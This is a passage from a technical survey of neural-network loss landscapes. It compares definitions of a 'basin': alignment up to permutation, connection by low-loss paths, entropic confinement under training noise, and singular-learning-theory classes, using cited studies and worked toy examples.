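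Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found similar behaviour in wide image classifiers. Halfway between two networks, the output of layer ℓ is approximately (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' outputs at that layer. The final outputs are therefore too small but still roughly proportional to the average of the two networks' final outputs. A classifier picks the class with the highest output, so accuracy barely changes, but the loss rises because the smaller outputs make the predictions less confident.

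Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the final outputs by a constant, which they chose using 20% of the test data. They then measured the loss barrier on the remaining 80%:

| Network | Dataset | Width multiplier | Barrier without reordering | Barrier after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 16 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
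| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

These are averages measured halfway between the networks, so one can be slightly negative. Weight matching raised the average barrier in three of the four cases, although results varied considerably between pairs.

The correction again moves the network off the line. Without it, the loss still rises between these networks, so they do not share a basin under a strict tolerance on the loss. They come much closer to sharing one if we use accuracy instead, which fell by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points at the halfway point. Width alone is not enough either, since Ito and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they weakened weight decay.

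The height of the barrier also doesn't measure how accuracy changes near the ends of the line. Kiss and colleagues found that test accuracy between aligned networks often rises slightly near each end before falling towards the middle. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the standard width, aligned them in 50 pairs and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. It fell by 0.07 points without alignment and hardly changed when they moved the networks the same distance in a random direction. The gain is small, but it suggests that the direction towards an aligned network is special even where a barrier remains.

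### Three meanings of "one basin up to permutation"

Researchers use this phrase for three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Every pair of networks can be aligned, possibly with a different reordering for each pair.
- Each network has one reordering that works with all the others, so that after reordering, every pair is linearly connected.
- One central network can be aligned with all the others, which need not be linearly connected to each other.

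If a single reordering per network aligns all pairs at once, then every pair can be aligned. If every pair can be aligned, then any network can serve as the centre. Neither implication holds in reverse.

For example, take three networks with two hidden units each, and suppose a pair is linearly connected if the weights of matched units point in directions 60° apart, but not if they are 120° apart. The units of the three networks point in these directions:

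- P: 0° and 180°
- Q: 60° and 240°
- R: 120° and 300°

Any two of these networks can be aligned by reordering their hidden units, but no choice of orders aligns all three pairs at once. If we match P's 0° unit with Q's 60° unit, and Q's 60° unit with R's 120° unit, then P's 0° unit is matched with R's 120° unit, which is 120° away. Swapping R's units aligns R with P but misaligns it with Q.

Sharma and colleagues argue that earlier experiments support only pairwise alignment. They also tested an intermediate claim, that one reordering can align two whole sequences of networks. The reordering from the end of training also aligned earlier checkpoints, pruned versions, and sibling networks copied from the original runs after about epoch 5. When they used the reordering to transfer a pruning pattern from one network to the other, the second network kept its full accuracy with about 7% of its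 weights.

The evidence is weaker for a single reordering that works with every independently trained network. Sharma and colleagues aligned each of two networks with a third, then measured the barrier between the first two. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it was much higher than when the two were aligned directly.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that the formal version of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture is stronger than the usual reading. It requires a single reordering of a network to remove its barriers with all the others, which keep their original order. Two straight segments of low loss would then join any two networks without reordering either one, and Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this.

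Sonthalia and colleagues, who trained the star model, proposed that networks too narrow for every pair to be aligned share a common centre. In residual networks of several widths, they found that barriers between the star model and ordinary networks were about a third as high as those between pairs of ordinary networks.

Their ImageNet result needs particular caution because the star model's training loss was 1.380, compared with 0.711 for an ordinary network. The barrier formula subtracts a weighted average of the losses at the two ends of the path, so a star model with a high loss can make the barrier look smaller. This does not affect their main CIFAR-10 result, where both kinds of network had a training loss of 0.001.

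Minima can also share a common centre without reordering. Lin, Li and Wu (2024) prove in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* that r minima of a linear network with L layers almost always share a centre if the hidden layers have more than 1 + r(L − 1) units. For ten minima and two layers, 12 units are enough. But the centre depends on which minima we choose, and the required width grows with their number, so the theorem does not provide one centre for all solutions of a given network.

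### What a failed search means

Any reordering, however it was found, gives an upper limit on the aligned barrier. A low barrier therefore shows that the networks are aligned, but when the barrier is high, a better reordering may still exist. Sharma and colleagues found this with early checkpoints and with pruned networks. For the pruned networks, weight matching missed a reordering that they found by aligning the unpruned versions.

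Sonthalia and colleagues conclude that the conjecture does not hold for narrow ResNets, because barriers remained after weight matching. Their measurements show only that weight matching did not find a suitable reordering, and they acknowledge that a better algorithm might help. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

In very small networks, we can check every reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that label a point (x₁, x₂) as positive when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Each has two hidden layers of two units. One network checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other checks them in the opposite order. Each layer has two orderings, so there are four combinations, and none removes the barrier. This proves that some perfect solutions cannot be aligned, but it does not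 refute the conjecture, because the researchers set the weights by hand instead of training with SGD.

### Two checkpoints from one run

For checkpoints from before and after a late transition, aligning the hidden units can change the result of the raw straight-line test only by placing separated checkpoints in the same basin. This is because the original order of the units is one of the allowed reorderings, so the aligned barrier is never higher than the raw one.

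If two checkpoints from the same run appear to be in different basins before reordering, reordering can place them in the same basin only if it lowers the barrier between them. This could happen if some units exchanged roles during training. Sharma and colleagues found that a single reordering kept two separate runs aligned from early checkpoints to the end of training, so widespread exchanges seem unlikely. Researchers should still try reordering before concluding that a run has changed basin, but they should keep the original order among the candidates because weight matching can return an order with a higher barrier.

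## Basins as regions joined by any low-loss path

A basin can also be defined by allowing any continuous path between networks, straight or curved. For a chosen loss level c, two networks are in the same basin if some path joins them without the loss exceeding c. These basins are the connected components of the sublevel set, which contains every parameter setting with loss at most c. This definition sorts networks into separate classes, which the straight-line test does not do even after reordering.

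The corresponding measure of separation is the minimax barrier. Every path from A to B has a highest loss, and we look for the path on which this highest loss is as low as possible:

minimax barrier(A, B) = min over paths γ of [max over t of L(γ(t))] − max(L(A), L(B))

If A and B both have zero loss, the minimax barrier is the height of the lowest pass between them.

### Classes, coordinates and levels

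This relation is transitive, because following a path from A to B and then one from B to C gives a path from A to C with no higher peak.

The minima (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) lie on the same branch of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, and they share a basin at every level because the branch joins them at zero loss. The two branches are in separate basins at any level below 1, since every path between them crosses a point where w₁w₂ = 0 and the loss is 1. The minimax barrier is therefore 0 within a branch and 1 between branches. The straight-line barrier, however, could be higher between two minima on the same branch than between minima on different branches.

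The basins also contain the same networks after any change of coordinates that is continuous and has a continuous inverse, because such a change maps paths to paths and doesn't alter any network's loss. For example, rescaling a weight or taking logarithms doesn't affect which minima on the hyperbola share a basin.

The definition still depends on a threshold c. Suppose three minima P, Q and R have zero loss, the lowest pass between P and Q is at 0.2, and the lowest pass between Q and R is at 0.6. The lowest pass between P and R must then be at 0.6, because a lower one would give a lower route from Q to R through P. There are three basins at c = 0.1, two at c = 0.4, and one at c = 0.6. Raising c can merge basins or add new ones around minima with higher loss, but it never splits one. The basins at all thresholds therefore form a tree whose branches join as c rises. Someone who reports that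 two networks share a basin should give the threshold.

### Swapping two units, with and without a spare

The |x| network with two ReLU units has two basins at every loss level from 0 up to, but not including, ½. As before, the incoming weights are (1, −1) at A and (−1, 1) at B, and all outgoing weights are 1.

On any path from A to B, u₁ goes from 1 to −1, so it is zero somewhere. At that point, unit 1 outputs 0 for both training inputs, and unit 2 can be active for only one of them. The network therefore outputs 0 for the other input, whose target is 1, and the mean squared error is at least ½.

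A path with three straight pieces reaches exactly this height. Keep the outgoing weights at 1 and move the incoming weights (u₁, u₂) as follows:

1. From (1, −1) to (0, −1). The loss rises from 0 to ½.
2. From (0, −1) to (−1, 0). The loss stays at ½, because the two units together still output 1 for the input −1.
3. From (−1, 0) to (−1, 1). The loss falls back to 0.

The minimax barrier is therefore ½, compared with 1 on the straight line. Halfway along the lower-loss path, both units have incoming weight −½ and are identical. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) studies paths of this kind in larger networks, where they join two equivalent minima through a saddle at which two units are identical.

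A third unit removes the barrier. Give it zero weights at the start, so that it contributes nothing. The following moves then swap units 1 and 2 while the network continues to return exactly |x| for every input:

| Move | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1. Raise u₃ to 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Shift outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
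| 3. Lower u₁ to −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Shift outgoing weight from unit 2 to unit 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Raise u₂ to 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Shift outgoing weight from unit 3 to unit 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Lower u₃ to 0, reaching B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The odd-numbered moves change the incoming weight of a unit whose outgoing weight is zero, so they do not affect the output. The even-numbered moves shift outgoing weight between two units with the same incoming weight and keep the total at 1, so they do not affect the output either. A and B therefore share a basin at every level, including zero.

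### How much width is enough

The same moves work in larger networks. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, start from a network that is just wide enough to reach zero loss and has only one solution, apart from reordering its units, so the reordered copies are isolated points. They prove that adding one unit to each hidden layer joins all these copies into a single connected set of zero loss. With one hidden layer and one spare unit, this set consists of flat pieces that meet each other, 12 if the smallest sufficient width is two and 60 if it is three.

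The theorem assumes a smooth activation function and excludes ReLU, whose rescaling symmetry would violate the assumption of a unique solution. It also does not establish whether the zero-loss set contains any other points. Şimşek and colleagues prove that it contains none for networks with one hidden layer, but only with a restricted class of activation functions and unlimited data covering the whole input space.

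Other theorems cover every solution but need far more units. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least 2N units, where N is the number of training examples. The theorem also assumes that the loss is a convex function of the network's outputs, that the later layers become steadily narrower, and that the activation function is of the leaky ReLU type, which scales negative inputs down instead of replacing them with zero. For ordinary ReLU, the proof needs 2N units in every hidden layer. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowers the requirement for the leaky type from 2N to N + 1. Even then, the first layer would need 50,001 units for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

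A network with one hidden layer of N units, trained on N examples, can have zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. The units' outputs on the examples form a square matrix H, with one column per unit. If the target outputs are linearly independent vectors, H must be invertible whenever the loss is zero, so its determinant cannot be zero. Swapping two units exchanges two columns of H and reverses the sign of the determinant. The determinant changes continuously along any path between the two orderings, so it must pass through zero, and the loss at that point cannot be zero.

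Nguyen's proof requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, so it does not cover the |x| network, but that network has a similar obstacle. With two units, the determinant of H is 1 at A and −1 at B, and it cannot be zero while the loss is zero.

Determinants also explain why the zero-loss set of a linear network with l layers has 2^(l−1) pieces whatever its width. In the setting of Zhao and colleagues, the input, the output and the amount of data grow with the hidden layers, so the network never gains a spare unit. The architecture can change the number of pieces. For a linear network with three single weights, the minima satisfy w₃w₂w₁ = 1 and form four pieces. A skip connection that adds the input to the output of the second layer changes the condition to w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1, and Zhao and colleagues show that the minima then form three pieces. There are three because w₁ and w₂ determine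 w₃ and can take any values except those with w₂w₁ = −1, a hyperbola that cuts the plane into three regions.

With weight decay, some of the moves in the table raise the total loss. Move 1 adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, which adds λ to the total loss if the penalty is λ times that sum. But a path can also transfer one ReLU unit's role to another by shrinking both of the first unit's weights to √(1 − s) while growing both of the second unit's weights to √s. The output and the penalty stay constant as s goes from 0 to 1. Three such transfers swap the units without raising the total loss.

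In *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) prove how the set of optimal solutions changes with width in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single output and weight decay. As the width grows, the solutions are at first finitely many isolated points, then some are joined, then every solution is joined to the copies made by reordering its hidden units, and finally all solutions form a single connected set. With N + 1 hidden units, where N is the number of training examples, every sublevel set of the total loss is connected. The |x| network has two training examples, so three units are enough to connect every sublevel set.

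If a small barrier is acceptable, the width need not depend on the number of examples. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, considers networks that take n numbers as input and have one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Each unit's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the training objective penalizes the absolute values of the outgoing weights. The loss must be convex in the network's output and have bounded slope, which excludes squared error.

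For any fixed level above the best value that arbitrarily wide networks can approach, any two networks below that level can be joined by a path that exceeds it by at most a constant times m^(−1/(n−1)), where m is the number of units and n is the number of inputs. This holds if n is at least 2 and m is large enough. With one input and at least four units, the path need not exceed the level at all. If the level instead follows the best achievable value as the network grows, the bound is a constant times m^(−1/(n+1)). Both bounds fall slowly when there are many inputs. For a fixed level, halving the bound takes 8 times as many units with 4 inputs and 2^783 times as many with 784 inputs.

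In small experiments, the paths were much better than these bounds suggest. Baturin trained networks with one, two or four inputs and searched for paths between 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 units. The loss on the best path for each pair exceeded the chosen level by at most 0.000017, compared with a median of 0.048 for the straight line.

### Finding paths between trained networks

None of these theorems applies directly to the image classifiers in common use, so researchers search for paths numerically. There are three main approaches:

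- The nudged elastic band treats the path as a chain of networks. It starts with a straight chain, uses the gradient to push each network downhill at right angles to the chain, and keeps the networks spread out along it. An automated version, AutoNEB, inserts more networks where the loss is still high.
- Trained curves have a fixed mathematical form, such as a line with one bend. The two ends stay in place while training moves the bend to lower the average loss at random points on the curve.
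- Layer-wise search moves one network towards the other a layer at a time, and retrains briefly after each small step.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found problems with the evidence from the two older methods, AutoNEB and trained curves. They ran the original AutoNEB code four times on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 and a well-trained one about 0.01, so these were not low-loss paths. They also report that a bug in the original code for trained curves limited the code to connecting networks that were already close together.

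Their own layer-wise method repeatedly moves the current layer's weights slightly towards the target, rescales them to restore the variance lost through averaging, and trains for a few steps to bring the loss back down. It usually works through the layers from input to output. For a pair of independently trained ResNet-18s, a carefully tuned search kept the training loss below 0.006 along the whole path. With ordinary settings, the method gave similar results for at least ten pairs of each of three main architectures, and it also connected networks trained with different amounts of weight decay.

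The search controls only the training loss. On the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose considerably between the two ends, so networks in the same basin can differ in how well they generalize.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the evidence to two image-generating diffusion models and two models that match images with captions, using a layer-wise search. Moving all the layers at once failed, and so did replacing the Adam optimizer with SGD in the retraining steps. Some layers stopped slightly short of the target weights, so the evidence for a complete connection is a little weaker than for classifiers. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the method of Tian and colleagues to connect independently trained networks that have grokked.

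In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) used a simpler method on small networks trained on MNIST. They added a penalty on the squared distance to a target network and gradually strengthened it, retraining each time. As the network moved towards the target, its error fluctuated by only about 1% of an untrained network's error.

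All these methods produce a finite series of networks, so researchers also need to check the loss between neighbours. Tian and colleagues did this for one transformer-based classifier by evaluating 50 points on each connecting segment, and the loss stayed low. Baturin used a bound on the slope of the loss to calculate the most it could rise between measured points.

If we find a low-loss path between two networks, they are in the same basin. As with reordering, though, a failed search doesn't prove that they are in different basins. To prove that, we need an argument that covers every path, like the one for the two-unit |x| network.

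### Why a run needs a rise in loss to leave

For checkpoints from a single training run, we often don't need to search for a path, because the run itself is one. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ 0

Because the loss never rises, once it is at most c it stays at most c. The rest of the trajectory is then a continuous path inside the sublevel set, so the run can't leave the basin at level c that it occupies.

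The second half of this argument applies to any continuous training run. If the training loss stays at or below c between two checkpoints, they are in the same basin at level c, however differently the two networks behave. So when a network's behaviour changes late in training while its training loss stays low, the run itself is a low-loss path from the old behaviour to the new one.

As its loss falls, a training run moves down the tree of basins into smaller ones. In the hyperbola example, the run from (2, 0) starts at a loss of 1, where the two branches still belong to one basin. As the loss falls, the run enters the positive branch's basin, and it cannot then cross to the negative branch's basin without climbing back to a loss of 1.

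### Discrete steps, spikes and weight decay

Real training moves in steps, and a large step can jump over a barrier. Suppose gradient descent on the double well (w² − 1)² starts at w = 1.2 with step size 1. The slope there is 2.112, so one step moves the run to w = −0.912, in the other well. The loss falls from 0.194 to 0.028, and the training record shows no rise. Yet the run has changed basin if, for example, a basin is a region joined by paths on which the loss never exceeds 0.5.

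To rule out such jumps, we can measure the loss on the straight segment between consecutive steps. For gradient descent on the full training set, the loss on the segment is also guaranteed never to exceed its starting value if the curvature along the segment is at most K in every direction and the step size is at most 2/K. In the example, the curvature at the start is 13.28, so the step size of 1 is far above the limit of about 0.15.

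SGD can raise the full training loss even with small steps, so the level c must be at least as high as the largest full training loss during the period in question. Researchers usually record the loss on each batch, or the full loss at occasional checkpoints, and either record can miss a brief rise in the full loss.

A visible spike in the loss means that a run may have changed basins, but does not prove it. In the |x| network with two units, a run from A to B must reach a loss of at least ½, but a run that reaches ½ can also return to A. With three units, a zero-loss path joins A and B, so a run that spikes on its way from one to the other ends in the basin where it started. After a spike, we would have to search for a lower-loss path between the checkpoints on either side. Failing to find one would not settle whether the run changed basins.

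Weight decay means that gradient flow lowers the total loss, which includes the penalty, and the training loss alone may rise. On the hyperbola with penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²), a run that starts at (1, 1) with zero training loss ends with a training loss of λ². In general, the training loss can rise between times s and t by at most

λ(‖w(s)‖² − ‖w(t)‖²)

For example, if λ = 0.001 and the sum of squared weights falls from 100 to 40, the training loss rises by at most 0.06. If this limit is too loose, we can measure the training loss directly. Researchers should state whether they are using the training loss or the total loss, since the two have different sublevel sets.

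### Is everything one basin?

This definition may not separate well-trained wide networks into different basins, an objection that also applies to basins of attraction for whole sets of minima. Tian and colleagues suggest that all solutions found by SGD may lie in one connected low-loss region, although they know of no theory that establishes this for the architectures they tested.

Describing some differences between networks seems to require a narrower definition of a basin. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) studied ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. Ensembles restricted to one basin performed worse than ordinary ones, although training them to imitate networks from other basins reduced the gap. If any two networks joined by a low-loss path were in the same basin, we could not describe this result as a difference between basins.

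The definition can still give several basins, such as two for the |x| network with two units and four for a linear network with three layers. The single basin it gives for many wide networks is therefore a discovery about those networks. A run whose training loss stays low throughout, including between steps, crosses no barrier in that loss. This rules out a common explanation of late transitions in such runs, in which the network is trapped behind a barrier and eventually escapes over it.

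The definition is less useful for predicting where training will go. Nguyen points out that even when every sublevel set is connected, saddle points or a bad starting point may keep gradient descent from reaching a global minimum. Two networks can also share a basin even though gradient flow would never take one to the other. For example, the gradient is zero everywhere on the seven-move path from A to B, so a network placed on it would stay there.

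## Basins as regions that noise does not leave

Curved paths of low loss join many separately trained networks, but a training run almost never follows one from its own solution to another, even though the weights keep moving. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) found that the weights of several image classifiers kept diffusing along the bottom of the landscape after the training loss was close to zero.

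Di Carlo and colleagues explain the puzzle by the width of the valley. The valley between two solutions can narrow even where the loss along its floor stays level, and noisy training then tends to drift back towards the wider ends. The narrow stretch is called an entropic barrier. In this sense, a basin is a region of low loss that a noisy training run is very unlikely to leave.

### How noise turns width into a force

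Take a valley with a level floor along the line x = 0:

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

Here g(y) > 0 is the curvature across the valley at position y, so the valley is narrow where g is large. Without noise, a network on the floor stays where it is. Now add random kicks that are equally strong in every direction and independent from one moment to the next. At temperature T, these kicks alone would increase the variance of each coordinate by 2T per unit of time. The motion becomes

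dx/dt = −g(y)x + noise

dy/dt = −½g′(y)x² + noise

The force along the valley follows in three steps:

1. Hold y fixed. The walls pull x back to 0 while the noise pushes it away, and the two balance when x has variance T/g(y).
2. If x settles much faster than y moves, replace x² by this variance. The average force on y is then −(T/2)·g′(y)/g(y).
3. This is minus the slope of (T/2)·ln g(y), so y moves as if the level floor had that height.

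With several stiff directions (directions of strong curvature), each adds its own term of this form.

Di Carlo and colleagues give T·ln g(y) instead of ½T·ln g(y), because their force on y omits the ½ in V. The long-run probability density, which is proportional to e^(−V/T), shows that the ½ is needed. Integrating it over x gives √(2πT/g(y)), so the density along the floor falls as 1/√g, not 1/g. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, do the same integral for a valley with a sloping floor and also get the ½. The error changes the size of the predicted effect but does not affect the experiments.

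Suppose the curvature doubles in 100 stiff directions between the end of a path and its middle. Each direction lowers the density there by a factor of √2, so together they lower it by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. A modest narrowing can therefore keep a run out of the middle of a path if it happens in many directions at once.

The temperature cancels out of this ratio, so on a level floor, weaker noise slows the drift but does not reduce the share of time the network spends in the middle in the long run. A loss barrier of height h, by contrast, lowers the density by a factor of e^(h/T), which grows without limit as the noise weakens. If the floor has height c(y), the effective height is c(y) + (T/2)·ln g(y), so strong enough noise can push a network uphill towards a wider stretch.

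### Noise that follows the curvature

Huang and Deng report that the noise in SGD is strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest, and that large fluctuations are often more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

This changes the force. If the temperature across the valley is proportional to the curvature, with value s·g(y), then x has the same variance s everywhere, and the effective height is ½s·g(y) instead of (T/2)·ln g(y). Summed over all directions, the effective height is ½s times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Wei and Schwab (2019) prove in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* that SGD lowers the trace in a certain class of valleys. They also derive a different form of noise that would lower the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues.

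The two kinds of noise give different basins on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is smallest on the positive branch at (1, 1). If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the density along the curve is proportional to 1/√(w₁² + w₂²). This density falls so slowly that its integral over the branch is infinite, so the noise does not confine a run to any part of the branch. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the effective height is s(w₁² + w₂²), which equals a weight decay penalty with λ = s, and the run drifts to (1, 1).

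We can produce the second kind of noise by adding a random error of variance v to the target at every step, which gives s = ηv. A step size of 0.01 and a variance of 0.1 pull the run towards (1, 1) as strongly as weight decay with λ = 0.001. Without these errors, SGD has no noise on the hyperbola, because a perfectly fitted example has zero gradient. The same is true of any network that fits every training example to zero loss, unless something else, such as random alterations of the images, adds noise.

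*Learning the identity* (2026) studies larger networks trained to return their input. Many weight settings have equal loss, and the paper adds an entropic term to the loss to predict which ones SGD favours.

### Narrow stretches on real paths

Di Carlo and colleagues trained several Wide ResNet-16-4 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, and used AutoNEB to find low-loss paths between them. Along these paths, the loss dropped just past each end and stayed about level in between. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue both rose sharply towards the interior. On one path, they also estimated part of the Hessian's spectrum from 1,024 training images. The entire estimated part shifted upwards, as a large entropic barrier would require.

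Di Carlo and colleagues point out that curvature kept rising even where the loss was level, so lower loss alone does not explain the rise. They also acknowledge that the path-finding method may bias the result. AutoNEB searches for low loss, not width, and it trained the networks on the path for only 25 epochs, compared with 200 for those at the ends. A wider route between the same two networks may exist, so the measured rise is better read as an upper limit on the narrowing that a run has to pass through.

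To observe the force directly, they placed networks on a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the effect, which depends on fluctuations across the valley that take several steps to build up. The networks drifted to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from it took longer. The loss rose during the last part of the drift. Smaller batches and larger learning rates both sped up the drift, even with time measured as steps multiplied by learning rate. The drift was also stronger with Adam, and with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

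These results match the direction of the toy model's force better than its exact form. In the model, the force is proportional to T, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch size should double the return time. Di Carlo and colleagues instead found that the return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. The uphill slope near the ends may explain part of the difference.

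A larger limitation is that the networks drifted off the path without the correction every 15 steps. The experiment is good evidence of a force along the path, but it does not establish that a network training freely would return to the solution at the end.

Di Carlo and colleagues also measured curvature along the straight lines between sibling networks, which share the early part of a training run. For both the loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. This ratio was larger for the loss than for the eigenvalue when the siblings had separated early, but smaller when they had separated late. The pattern held for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. They conclude that curvature barriers outlast loss barriers and help determine where a network ends up.

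However, the two ratios are hard to compare. A tiny rise in loss can produce a large ratio if the loss is near zero. The largest eigenvalue describes only one direction, and doubling it alone would lower the density by a factor of just √2.

### Other measurements of confinement

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, timed how long SGD took to escape from a local minimum in a linear network with 170 parameters. They inferred a barrier of about 0.15 from how the escape time changed with the learning rate. That is about 50 times the 0.003 they calculated for the lowest pass, a difference they attribute to entropic and curvature effects.

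The toy model casts doubt on this explanation. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, narrowing multiplies the escape time by the same factor at every temperature, so it should not affect a barrier height inferred from how the escape time changes with temperature. The inferred height also depends on the constant that converts learning rate and batch size into a temperature.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that valley width had only a slight effect in language models (*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*). If width had no influence, doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps should lead to about the same place. They trained a small GPT-2 at three learning rates, and the results nearly coincided, with slightly lower losses at the smaller rates. This suggests that the valley narrows a little in the direction of travel, at least early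 in training.

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained image classifiers with noise like that in the toy model and saw no caging, the kind of temporary trapping that particles undergo in a glass. This is evidence against small basins, but a run could still be confined to a region so large that it never reaches the edge.

### From confinement to a definition

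An exact definition has to specify the optimizer, its settings and a length of time. For example, we could call a region a basin if a run that starts inside it has less than a 1% chance of leaving within 100,000 steps. Deciding which networks share a basin is harder. If two networks share a basin whenever a run can get from one to the other within 100,000 steps, then A may share a basin with B, and B with C, but not A with C, because getting from A to C may take 200,000 steps. Networks divide clearly into basins only if runs move around within each region much faster than they move between regions.

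In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from an SGD run on MNIST and continued training each one without noise, using the full training set at every step, so that it descended into the nearest valley. They called the run frozen once all later checkpoints led to networks that misclassified nearly the same test images. Stronger noise delayed freezing, but in most settings the run froze by the time it classified every training image correctly.

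This test compares the networks' mistakes rather than their positions. Yang and colleagues also found loss barriers on the lines between the valleys, so the confinement they measured may not be purely entropic.

### Random perturbations of language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add noise to a finished model instead of following its training. Let S(θ) be the benchmark score, between 0 and 1, of a model with parameters θ. The model has a σ-basin if

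S(θ) − average of S(θ + ε) ≤ τ

where ε adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to every parameter, and τ is a small tolerance.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, noise of scale 0.0015 left the scores for mathematics and general knowledge unchanged at 0.84 and 0.76. The coding score stayed near 0.88 up to about the same scale, then fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues found hardly any basin in a model with half a billion parameters, and a basin nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's in a model with 32 billion.

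In the worst direction, every score collapsed at the smallest distance tested. Random noise barely moves the model along such a direction because it is spread across so many others. At σ = 0.003, it moves the 7-billion-parameter model a total distance of about 251, but only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in all directions for a model with noise added to its weights, but at this σ the limit holds only within a radius of about 0.01. For comparison, fine-tuning on a common set of instructions moved the model by 3.14.

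Whether the basin has a sharp edge also depends on how the model is scored. Chen and colleagues found a smooth surface when they used a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns to text. They argue that the basin is more than an effect of marking answers right or wrong, because inside it the wording of an answer often changes while the answer stays correct.

We can apply the same definition to the hyperbola by using the rise in loss instead of the fall in score. At a minimum (w₁, w₂), the average rise is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. For σ = 0.1, this is 0.0201 at (1, 1) and 0.0426 at (2, 0.5). With a tolerance of 0.03, only (1, 1) has a 0.1-basin, although both networks compute the same function.

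A σ-basin describes the surroundings of one network and does not determine whether two networks share a basin. Two networks separated by a distance of less than 251 could still differ in a harmful direction.

### Different noise, different basins

Under both notions, the basins depend on more than the loss. Cutting the learning rate can put another part of the valley out of reach for the rest of training, even though the weights and the loss stay the same. The optimizer matters too. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, doubling the gradient noise makes the entropic force four times as strong under SGD, but only twice as strong under a simplified version of Adam. For a finished language model, the basin is wide under random perturbations but almost vanishes under adversarial ones.

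Training can also widen the basin a network ends up in. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with random noise added to its weights. Perturbations of scale 0.035 then raised its loss from 3.11 to 3.52, whereas after ordinary training they raised it from 3.05 to 7.41.

When a run changes suddenly after a long plateau, noise may have carried it out of a region where it would otherwise have stayed, or it may have drifted slowly and steadily along a valley. Both can produce the same curve. To tell them apart, researchers could restart training many times from one checkpoint on the plateau, with different random batches, and measure how long each run takes to change. If the run has to escape from a region, the standard deviation of these times should be about equal to their mean, whereas if it is drifting, the change should come at nearly the same time in every run.

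## Basins as regions around a type of singularity

Two minima with equal loss can differ in how fast the low-loss region around them shrinks as we lower the maximum loss allowed. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models whose best parameters are not isolated, classifies minima by this rate. Under this definition, a basin is a region around one kind of minimum, and a network changes basin when it moves to a region around another kind.

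### How the volume of good settings shrinks

Choose a minimum w* and a small ball around it in which the loss is nowhere lower. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than ε above L(w*). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a result of Watanabe's to show that as ε shrinks to zero,

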